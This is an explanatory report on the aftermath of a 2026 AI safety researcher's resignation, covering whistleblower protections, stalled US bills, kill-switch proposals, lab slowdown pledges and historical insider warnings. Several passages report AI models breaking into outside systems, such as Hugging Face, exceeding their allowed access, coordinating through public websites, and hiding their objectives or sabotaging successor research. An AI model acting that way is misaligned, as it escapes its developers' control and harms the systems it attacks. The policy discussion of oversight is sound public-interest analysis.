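Bullock and Arnold warn that if protection is too broad, disgruntled employees could give a lab's technical secrets to its competitors with impunity. This is a good reason to limit who may receive a report, but a weaker reason to limit what employees may report, because a congressional committee that learns a trade secret is unlikely to use it to compete with the lab. A confidential report that is wrong about a danger takes up some of officials' time and causes the company some trouble, whereas a working jailbreak can't be withdrawn once an employee publishes it.

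The federal bill follows this reasoning by covering many kinds of danger but protecting reports to only a few recipients. Gitau and colleagues would go further and protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This raises the same objection as the Right to Warn letter's last demand, that employees would decide for themselves when other channels had failed. A compromise would protect employees who say publicly that a serious danger exists and that officials have not acted, but still forbid them to publish technical details that would help an attacker or a competitor.

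Broad protection can also shelter people who are about to lose their jobs for other reasons. Gitau and colleagues want the law to presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report. An engineer who expects a bad performance review could then report a danger the week before, and the company would have to show that any punishment wasn't retaliation. It could do so with earlier records of poor work, so the risk is manageable for a large lab with a legal department. The risk is greater for a start-up with eight employees and no written reviews, and the federal bill would cover such companies too.

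A more basic limit, even for the best-drafted protection, is that the United States has no general regulator for frontier AI. The tester would first have to work out which agency might understand her report. The federal bill would bar her employer from punishing her for sending it, but would not require anyone to investigate it or even reply.

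## Did the 2026 warning lead lawmakers to regulate AI?

By early December 2026, three months after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Congress had passed no law to make frontier labs safer. His warning drew in more lawmakers than earlier warnings had, and for a few days senators from both parties seemed close to agreeing on a bill, but the talks stalled. Most of the rival bills predated his resignation.

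### The first reactions

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont responded the day after Coxon's post. He said the people building AI admitted that it could threaten humanity's future, so he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, called the situation an emergency and demanded hearings. According to Common Dreams, the two men had announced their plan for a joint ban the week before, so they already supported one when Coxon posted.

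Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, matters more to the outcome because he chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the department where the government's AI safety researchers work. On the television programme *The View*, he pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", which he was writing with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. Rozen, who covered the week for Reuters, found the reaction broader than after earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff. It included lawmakers who do not often engage forcefully in debates about AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a House Republican, asked for a special session on the subject, and Senator Mark Kelly, a possible Democratic presidential candidate, wrote that Washington needed to "wake up". Still, more Democrats than Republicans called for rules.

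Some of the firmest steps lawmakers took that week concerned the summer's incidents. On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face breach. He also announced plans for a subcommittee investigation. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote separately about reports that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to coordinate with one another.

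UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham acknowledged the risks in the House of Commons on 9 September and invited MPs of all parties to join the discussion, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He said he had given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, but that promotion came before the resignation. A Commons committee had congratulated Narayan on the promotion in a letter dated 4 September, which also raised the escape of OpenAI's models (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

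Coxon's influence is easier to see in another committee's actions a week later. Its chair, Liam Byrne, called the head of the UK AI Security Institute to give evidence on 13 October, and his letter cited Coxon's resignation alongside warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning called to UK parliament* (Koopman, 2026) reported that MPs had invited Coxon too. Byrne doubted that voluntary self-regulation could last. Asked what the authorities could do if a company ignored safety warnings and released a dangerous model, he said Britain had no safeguards to stop it. But he thought British rules would not be enough unless the United States and China agreed on a regime of their own.

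### What the senators were drafting

Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had not published a text by mid-September, so outsiders knew about their bill only through people involved in the talks. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) summarised what those people had told Rozen. The bill would apply to the most advanced models, which in the United States meant those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

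Its central idea was a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The negotiators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that they had done so, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). For example, if a lab planned to release a model that could provide detailed information about viruses, the secretary could ask what tests it had run and what safeguards it had added.

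The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not decided how far this power would extend. Even a strong version would not have covered testing before release, which is when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Coxon was as worried about the models labs might build as about those they might sell, and he had suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which went further than anything reported about the draft.

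The draft would also preempt, or override, state AI laws. Companies dislike following different rules in different states, so preemption is the main thing Congress can offer them in return for accepting federal duties. For people who support the existing state laws, preemption also makes a weak bill worse than no bill. If the federal duty of care turned out vague and the override broad, California's labs could end up with fewer enforceable obligations than before Coxon resigned.

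Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, made this objection. She was not part of the negotiations. She opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, and she wanted independent testing. A coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made similar demands in a letter to the Senate on 16 September (ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted binding government standards, independent audits of the models, and freedom for states to go further. Twenty organisations and Daniel Kokotajlo signed the letter.

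The other dispute was over who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test them. Several Republicans wanted industry to take the lead. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected President Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, but he still thought companies should first work out how to regulate themselves, and Congress could then write some of their rules into law. A government tester can be slow or lack expertise, but a company testing its own model stands to lose money if the model fails the test.

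### From momentum to standstill

On the morning of 10 September, two days after the resignation, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on the news site Semafor that the senators might introduce their bill as early as the following week. Less than 24 hours later, Semafor published *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, which predicted "a rocky road ahead". Cantwell had posted her concerns on X on 9 September, before the first story appeared, so the second report was less of a reversal than the headlines suggest.

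On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the Senate talks. But on 14 September, President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

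By 15 September, few people in the Capitol expected a vote. Thune told reporters he thought the bill was the right approach but that they would see "if it gets any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not see a solution that would reach a vote in the time available. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

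Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* that the Associated Press heard much the same from both parties. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed other unfinished business, including the budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment", and a researcher's resignation had evidently not been one for most of his colleagues.

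The negotiators also had little time. The House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that it would not act on AI before leaving. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes out of 100, so the negotiators needed support from both parties.

On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said they still had no bipartisan agreement, so any markup (the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it) would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. He said this frustrated him.

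### The rival bills

Other lawmakers had their own proposals, which differed mainly in how much power they gave the government.

Sanders and Casar proposed the strictest bill, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress set up a regulator. It came closest to what Coxon asked for, but it was also the least likely to pass, because congressional leaders opposed far milder rules. Johnson ruled out any moratorium, saying the United States would lose its lead over China.

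Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit their most advanced models to an Energy Department programme, which would test them for dangers such as loss of control before deployment. Hawley thought the administration was already doing some of this informally, and he wanted a fixed process so that it would continue. Solender (2026) reported on 15 September, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. They argued in their letter that recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the danger.

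In the House, a bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large developers to publish safety frameworks that address catastrophic risk. It lost support among safety advocates and some Democrats because it would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan said the bill should "just be the start".

Two bills concerned a "kill switch", a way of shutting down a dangerous system. A proposal by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to suspend or shut down a model that could cause catastrophic harm. According to Lieu's office, it would cover companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally only models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. Fines could reach $20 million a day, so 25 days at the maximum would equal a year's AI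 revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, preferred to let the company control the switch. He planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate but fails if a single senator objects. He told Everett and Gold (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that he did not know whether anyone would object. He considered a broader AI bill "impossible" before the elections and unlikely to pass in the weeks after.

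The difference between the two kill switches matters because a company would lose revenue by shutting down its best model and might hesitate while its competitors kept going. An official would not lose revenue, but might act too late or for political reasons. Either switch works only if somebody notices the problem. Anthropic discovered in July that its models had been breaking into outside systems since April, so for about three months nobody would have known to use either switch.

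### A voluntary process at the White House

The Trump administration had begun a less binding approach before Coxon resigned. In August the White House gave a few technology companies a general outline of a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before wide release, but it did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked to see them, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Coxon's warning did not prompt the advocates' request, because Semafor reported it on 8 September and he did not post until that evening.

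A voluntary process can start at once and change quickly as models improve, while a law may take years. Companies also have some reason to cooperate with a government that buys their products and controls their exports. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept an unpublished promise, and a company can drop a promise it finds too expensive, as Coxon expected labs under competitive pressure to do.

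Johnson said on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. He argued that the companies could police themselves and slow down if they wanted to. His argument does not answer the objection, shared by Coxon and several executives, that a lab slowing down alone would fall behind.

### Anthropic's bill and the end of the year

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic, the company Coxon had left, had been quietly showing lawmakers its own draft bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack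 or a model evading its developer's controls.

The word "imminent" matters because a danger like the one Evan Hubinger had described, of AI killing everyone within a decade, might not count as imminent until it was too late to block anything.

Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess the labs and would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger. The labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Companies pay their financial auditors in a similar way, and this arrangement has a familiar weakness. An auditor who is paid regardless of what she finds may still go easy on a client to keep its business.

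The draft would also override some state laws. Semafor described a backlash that put Anthropic on the defensive (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). Anthropic answered that it had openly advocated these policies since June, so it did not devise them in response to Coxon.

Sanders said after the November elections that AI had become a major campaign issue all over the country. But the bills were still in committee in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), and members were already describing what they would do in the Congress that convenes in January. The stalled bills included kill-switch proposals, so Kennedy's shortcut had not produced a law.

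When a Congress ends, its unfinished bills expire. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but they have to start over with new committees and some new colleagues. Unless Congress acts in the last weeks of 2026, the proposals that Coxon's warning helped to publicise will lapse within four months of his resignation.

### How much was Coxon's doing?

The strongest claim for his influence comes from people close to the Senate talks. They told Semafor that his resignation had largely motivated the bill, LaCasse reported. They were in a position to know, but they spoke anonymously and may have wanted to present the bill as an answer to the week's biggest story.

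Taken literally, the claim cannot be right. Thune had already spent "quite a while" on the bill by the end of July, he told Reuters. Aides said it built on a bill that he and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress, which ended in January 2025. Cruz had also scheduled a markup before the August recess, then cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The sources may have meant that the resignation gave a slow project new urgency, which fits the evidence much better.

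The dates of the other proposals tell a similar story.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | First public | Before Coxon resigned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Autumn 2025 | Yes |
| House framework bill | Obernolte, Trahan | 4 June 2026, as a draft | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | 23 July 2026 | Yes |
| Senate safety bill | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | By late July 2026 | Yes |
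| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Casar | The week before he resigned | Yes |
| Company-held kill switch | Kennedy | Mid-September 2026 | No |

Only Kennedy's bill appeared after the resignation, and Lieu and Moran's bill already contained its central idea. Fortune (2026) dated Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to the previous autumn, and *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (Axios, 2026) reported the release of Obernolte and Trahan's draft.

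Lieu and Moran's bill has a much clearer cause. They introduced it within days of OpenAI disclosing the Hugging Face breach (Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The incidents also led Casar to question Anthropic in August. On 2 September, six days before Coxon resigned, he wrote again to complain that the company had not released its logs or fully answered most of his questions (Greg Casar's office, 2026).

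In July, the breach alone led to a new bill and a series of detailed letters, though most members of Congress ignored it. Coxon's resignation prompted Luna, Kelly and others who had rarely pressed the subject to talk about AI, but it produced little new legislation. The comparison is rough because by September lawmakers were reacting to both events. ARI's letter, for example, cited both the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" as reasons to act.

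Company lobbying is harder to separate from the warning. On 9 September OpenAI published a call for mandatory national safety requirements and emailed congressional offices, urging them to "act now". The day before, Coxon had accused the company of gambling with people's lives, so it may have been responding to him. But it may equally have already prepared the campaign, because it was also under pressure over its own models' behaviour. OpenAI's internal drafts could show which explanation is right, as could versions of the Senate bill from before and after 8 September.

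The election gave candidates a reason to repeat a warning that voters had heard of, but it also sent lawmakers home within weeks, before they could turn the concern into a law. If Coxon had resigned in February, the negotiators would have had months to settle their differences. They probably still would not have settled them, since Trump would have opposed them and could have vetoed the result.

The timing of two California laws makes it easy to mistake them for a response to Coxon. Governor Gavin Newsom announced on 9 September that he had signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which LaCasse describes as landmark AI safety bills. SB 813 requires California to designate independent organisations by 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers.

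California's legislators had passed both bills before he resigned, so his warning did not prompt them. He could have influenced only the governor's decision to sign, and he had one day to do so. Neither law contains the kill switch that Newsom rejected when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Both laws also take effect slowly enough for Congress to interfere. If in 2027 it passed a three-year override like Obernolte and Trahan's, parts of both laws could be suspended before the first verifier or auditor started work.

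## Did the companies change, and what is lost when critics leave?

No federal law was in force, so most of the changes the labs made after the warnings were voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic dropped most of their gag clauses in 2024. Neither has publicly promised to protect an employee who tells the press about a danger. Their chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, but by December it had produced only short delays.

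OpenAI made several changes in 2024. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and on 28 May, eleven days after Jan Leike explained his resignation, it set up a Safety and Security Committee. Sam Altman sat on the committee at first, so he was helping to review his own decisions. He left in September, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management and gave it the power to delay a release. In October the company published its policy on raising concerns, which confirms that staff may take them to government agencies.

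Anthropic had a smaller version of the same problem. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He wrote that Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. The removals began after the OpenAI scandal but three days before the Right to Warn letter, so the scandal is the more likely cause. In October Anthropic added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it thinks increasingly capable models need. Anthropic (2026) also offers a separate document on the policy's web page about reporting breaches and preventing retaliation.

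The table compares the companies' public commitments with the letter's four demands.

| Demand | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bans on criticism over risk | May 2024, except in mutual agreements | October 2024, for safety concerns | None known |
| Anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | Company hotline by June 2024 | Internal anonymous route, October 2024 | Google's general helpline, before 2024 |
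| A culture of open criticism | Only the right to approach agencies, October 2024 | Only the limit on non-disparagement terms, October 2024 | None known |
| No retaliation for going public as a last resort | None known | None known | None known |

The anonymous channels are weaker than the letter's signers wanted because the companies run them. California has required large developers to have such a channel since January 2026, so a lab no longer deserves much credit for having one. Google DeepMind has promised the least in public, perhaps because most of the criticism was about OpenAI.

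OpenAI, however, dissolved three teams that worked on long-term risk or the company's mission. Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. Anthropic removed this core commitment in early 2026, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported. Three more versions of the policy took effect between late April and early July, so an employee who wants to report a breach has to check which promises still apply.

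### Did any lab slow down?

The labs paused some work in the summer of 2026, but reports differ on how much. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins. According to Huamani, the companies said they were pausing some evaluations, which are tests of models, not training runs. Huamani's account is probably closer to the truth, at least for OpenAI. On 8 September, the day Jacob Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

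Coxon's resignation may have hastened Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, which he published four days later, but it can't have given him the idea, because he had held much the same view for some time. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that he had told the Davos meeting that AI was progressing too fast. In June Anthropic had called for an option to slow or temporarily pause development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Amodei's reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He did not give the resignation as a reason. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet.

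Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step alone, admitting embedded evaluators. These are outside specialists, such as staff from the testing organisation METR, who get roughly the same access as an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.

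Embedded evaluators could make the public less dependent on whistleblowers, since they see internal work without owning the company's shares or needing a promotion. But a lab that admits them voluntarily can also end their access. If they may publish only what the company approves, they will be no freer to speak publicly than its staff.

Altman wanted action from Congress too. OpenAI had urged lawmakers on 9 September to pass mandatory safety requirements, but Constantin reported that he promised to slow down without waiting for Congress (*Sam Altman*, 2026). Like Amodei, he said that pacing did not mean stopping. He expected the shift towards safety to have a downside and thought it worth accepting to keep people confident in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check such a promise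 because they do not know how fast the company would otherwise have gone.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in late September that AI companies were discussing audits of one another, and in October that six of them had signed a White House accord. Amodei (2026) wrote in his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the accord encouraged measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, and that Anthropic had begun working with its own evaluators.

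Meanwhile Anthropic kept releasing models. Its *Announcements* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and describes them as the company's most capable models for demanding technical work. The next day the company began presenting its shares to investors. Anthropic may still have slowed down, since the releases might have come even earlier without the new caution.

The clearest evidence of slowing came on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei had disclosed a delay in training. Anthropic also promised that its researchers would wait 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time.

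The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought the promise pitifully small. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he wrote that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50, and that he wanted the car to stop.

The arithmetic supports his claim about the size of the delay. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total twelve weeks. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and twelve weeks is less than a quarter of a year. The effective delay would be even shorter if researchers kept working with the previous model while they waited.

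The wait could also help by giving testers two weeks to look for signs that a model is sabotaging research or hiding its aims before it helps build its successor. Amodei called the wait a small first step and an experiment. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

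The waiting period is not part of Anthropic's formal scaling policy. The version in force on 2 December had taken effect on 8 July, before most of the summer's disclosures and two months before Coxon resigned. Amodei said he hoped to formalise the new steps over time.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October. OpenAI has published no comparable document, and Nolan reported in September that its share offering was slipping towards 2027. Anthropic's risk factors section was unusually long. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the equivalent section for SpaceX, which also develops AI, ran to only 38 pages. By word count, Anthropic's section was about four and a half times as long as Meta's had been, according to figures in Mills.

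Several of the risks affect whether the company could notice a danger in time. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and the company warned that misaligned models could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in their successors. Nolan also reported that Anthropic warned its models are getting better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". A catastrophe might cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover.

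Securities law requires a prospectus to tell investors how they might lose money, which is largely why Anthropic's describes a disaster partly as a threat to its reputation and business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing had little on the risks to everyone else, and proposed a second kind of prospectus for the public. This would be an improvement if someone could penalise false statements in it, as investors can by suing over the existing kind.

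Anthropic also warned investors that speaking about AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts or visa decisions, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company expects to keep speaking out anyway. A company can thus face a milder version of its employees' choice between staying quiet and speaking out at some risk.

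Investors who take the warnings seriously can sell their shares but will struggle to change the company. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that a special class of shares lets the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely. Together with employees, they can overrule the trust that the company created to protect its mission. He also read the filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow down alone, apart from admitting evaluators, and that its business depended on using AI to improve AI. The 14-day wait, announced a month later, is an exception to the first of these, but it hardly changes the company's dependence on using AI to improve AI.

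### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed the choice facing worried employees in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He wrote that people who think an organisation is getting worse can leave ("exit") or complain and try to change it ("voice"). Customers mostly use exit, and managers notice when sales fall. Voice takes more effort, but managers learn from it what is wrong. Loyal members are slower to leave, which gives their complaints time to work.

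Departures can weaken criticism inside an organization, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian state railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain moved their goods to the lorries, and the railway could rely on public money to cover the lost income. Losing a safety researcher may put similarly little pressure on a lab with billions from investors and a long queue of applicants.

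Suppose a lab's release committee has seven members and delays a launch if four of them ask, as four usually do. If one of those four resigns in protest and the company replaces her with someone less worried, the next launch goes ahead on schedule. Her resignation would do more good than staying only if its public effect outweighed the loss of her vote.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams when their leaders left, so the colleagues who stayed lost their teams too. This is some evidence of what is lost when critics leave, but the leaders may also have left because they could see that the company was losing interest in their work.

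At Anthropic, Coxon's departure made some colleagues more outspoken. Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton confirmed parts of his warning within days. Outsiders can't see whether those who stayed also became more careful in their daily decisions.

Hirschman recognised that an organisation can still harm people after they leave it. A customer who leaves a bad restaurant no longer has to eat there, but a researcher who fears that AI will kill everyone is no safer after resigning. She is therefore choosing whether to complain from inside the company or from outside.

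Coxon gave up little influence by leaving Anthropic. He had been there for four months and held no senior post, and he gained an enormous audience. He had also worked on making models more capable, so his departure took some effort away from the work he feared. Mrinank Sharma had led a safety research team and written two internal memos that colleagues could read and act on. He gave up that influence when he left, and he could not repeat the memos' contents in his public letter.

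Companies may care about losing people even when they ignore what those people say. Amodei wrote that when candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He claimed that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but cautioned that candidates may name a practice to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what matters to recruits.

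Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a company that they hoped would be more careful, and Leike later joined them. But their company also became a powerful competitor to OpenAI. Amodei acknowledged that a leading position helps Anthropic influence other companies but also speeds up the field.

Employees' objections carry the most weight when managers believe that people will leave if they are ignored. The OpenAI staff who threatened to quit over Altman's dismissal in 2023 showed that a lab's employees can overturn a decision when enough of them act together. Coxon seems to have had something similar in mind. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he urged researchers to consider taking "this moment to call for different conditions", which falls short of telling everyone to resign. If the 533 Anthropic employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day had asked their own company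 for a specific change and threatened to leave, managers would have found it much harder to refuse.

### Why people stay

Marks thought developers carry on because of commercial pressure and distrust of their rivals. City AM reported that Hubinger was less worried about current models than about a future superintelligence that AI systems help to create. For someone with that view, the most useful time to be inside a lab may be yet to come. Even Brundage recommended OpenAI to safety researchers when he left.

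Amodei's case for staying rests on the claim that the danger depends on how developers build AI, so careful people can reduce it. Mowshowitz doubts that good management and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence, and Coxon expected competition to make developers less cautious.

Whether an employee does more good by staying or leaving depends largely on who would replace her. Staying could prevent harm if her successor would be less careful, but if the successor would be just as good, she adds little by staying, and a public warning may do more good. Employees judge this poorly because people like to believe they are irreplaceable, especially when they would lose unvested shares by leaving. That belief can also keep an employee in place as things get worse, since each new danger seems to make her presence more necessary.

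### Is it safe to object from inside?

Staying is only useful if employees can disagree without losing their jobs. The best-known recent test of this is OpenAI's disputed dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. They cite a Wall Street Journal report that described her as an opponent of "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT feature for sexual content. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination, not for her objections, and she denies the accusation.

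The timing looks suspicious but is weak evidence by itself, because objecting is a normal part of a safety executive's job. If she objected to something every eight weeks, a dismissal on a random day would fall within four weeks of her latest objection half the time. Three facts that would help more are not public: whether the male employee she allegedly discriminated against complained before she opposed the launch, whether the people who dismissed her knew of her opposition, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints about other executives.

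Uncertainty about whether OpenAI retaliated may be enough to keep her former colleagues quiet, even those who doubt that it did. If OpenAI's account is true, the company has a reason to let an independent investigator confirm it, although the man who complained may want privacy.

Hubinger kept his job after publicly backing Coxon, which is more encouraging. But he was describing a general danger that his chief executive also talks about, and he did not try to stop a product. Nobody outside the labs knows how many employees have tried to stop one, or what happened to those who did.

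## What followed insider warnings in other industries?

It is too early to know the full effect of the AI warnings, but the results of similar warnings by insiders in other industries are already visible. In 1976 three engineers left General Electric (GE) to campaign against nuclear power. In 2001 Sherron Watkins told the head of the energy company Enron that its accounts were false. In 2021 Frances Haugen gave Facebook's internal research to the press and to the US government. All of them testified to Congress, but only the Enron case led to a federal law within a year, and Enron had collapsed before the law passed.

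### Three engineers leave General Electric

Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh resigned from GE's nuclear division in San Jose, California, on 2 February 1976. TIME's *The San Jose Three* described them as experts. Minor was responsible for safety and control systems at many plants, Hubbard designed control rooms, and Bridenbaugh had led an industry review of the devices that contain radiation.

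In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) called nuclear reactors and weapons "a serious danger to the future of all life". His claim was as sweeping as Jacob Coxon's about AI fifty years later, and the engineers offered little more new evidence than Coxon did. TIME noted that they presented no new arguments at their press conference. Minor said a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had shaken his confidence in certain safety systems, but the public had known about that fire for almost a year.

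GE said the three had never told managers of "any broad concern" about nuclear power. According to *In Memoriam*, an obituary by Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group that worked with Bridenbaugh, he had tried to get GE, the federal regulator and the plants' owners to fix a weakness in one type of containment, the structure meant to keep radiation in after an accident. Both accounts could be true, since an engineer can complain about one type of containment without questioning the whole industry.

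Sceptics also noticed that all three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian group that taught reverence for life. Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes might have "sensitized" them to the hazards. Because they shared this influence, their resignations were closer to one piece of evidence than three.

They left GE without knowing how they would support their families. Minor had worked there for sixteen years and earned $30,000 a year, according to Ann Arbor District Library's *Special Report*, a newspaper article from the campaign. That would be well over $150,000 today. They later stayed in their profession by founding a consulting firm that advised governments on nuclear power.

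Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy opened hearings on the safety charges 16 days after the resignations. Its published record, *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), runs to 1,797 pages.

### Proposition 15

The engineers had resigned to work full-time for Proposition 15, a measure already on California's June ballot. It would have restricted nuclear plants unless two conditions were met. Accident victims had to be able to claim full compensation, which meant removing a federal limit of $560 million. The state legislature also had to find, by a two-thirds vote, that the safety systems worked and the waste could be stored safely. Otherwise, existing plants would have had to cut output to 60% of capacity and later reduce it further each year.

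Voters rejected the measure on 8 June by 67.49% to 32.51%, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)*. The result doesn't show that they weighed the engineers' warning and found it wrong. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976), a law-journal article, reported that utilities and nuclear manufacturers had $7 million to spend against the measure, while its supporters had $1 million.

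Most voters also knew very little about nuclear plants. *Evaluating nuclear power* (Hensler and Hensler, 1979), a survey of more than 1,000 adults about the measure, found that people's knowledge had almost no connection with whether they favoured nuclear power. Opposition came mainly from a general belief that the plants were risky, so more technical detail from the engineers might have changed few votes. The full report found that two-thirds of the public still supported nuclear development in 1978.

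The campaign did better in the legislature. On 2 June, six days before the vote and four months after the resignations, California enacted three nuclear laws. One barred new plants until the federal government found that a technology existed for reprocessing used fuel, and another set a similar condition for disposing of high-level waste. Both exempted existing plants. The third law ordered a study of building reactors underground.

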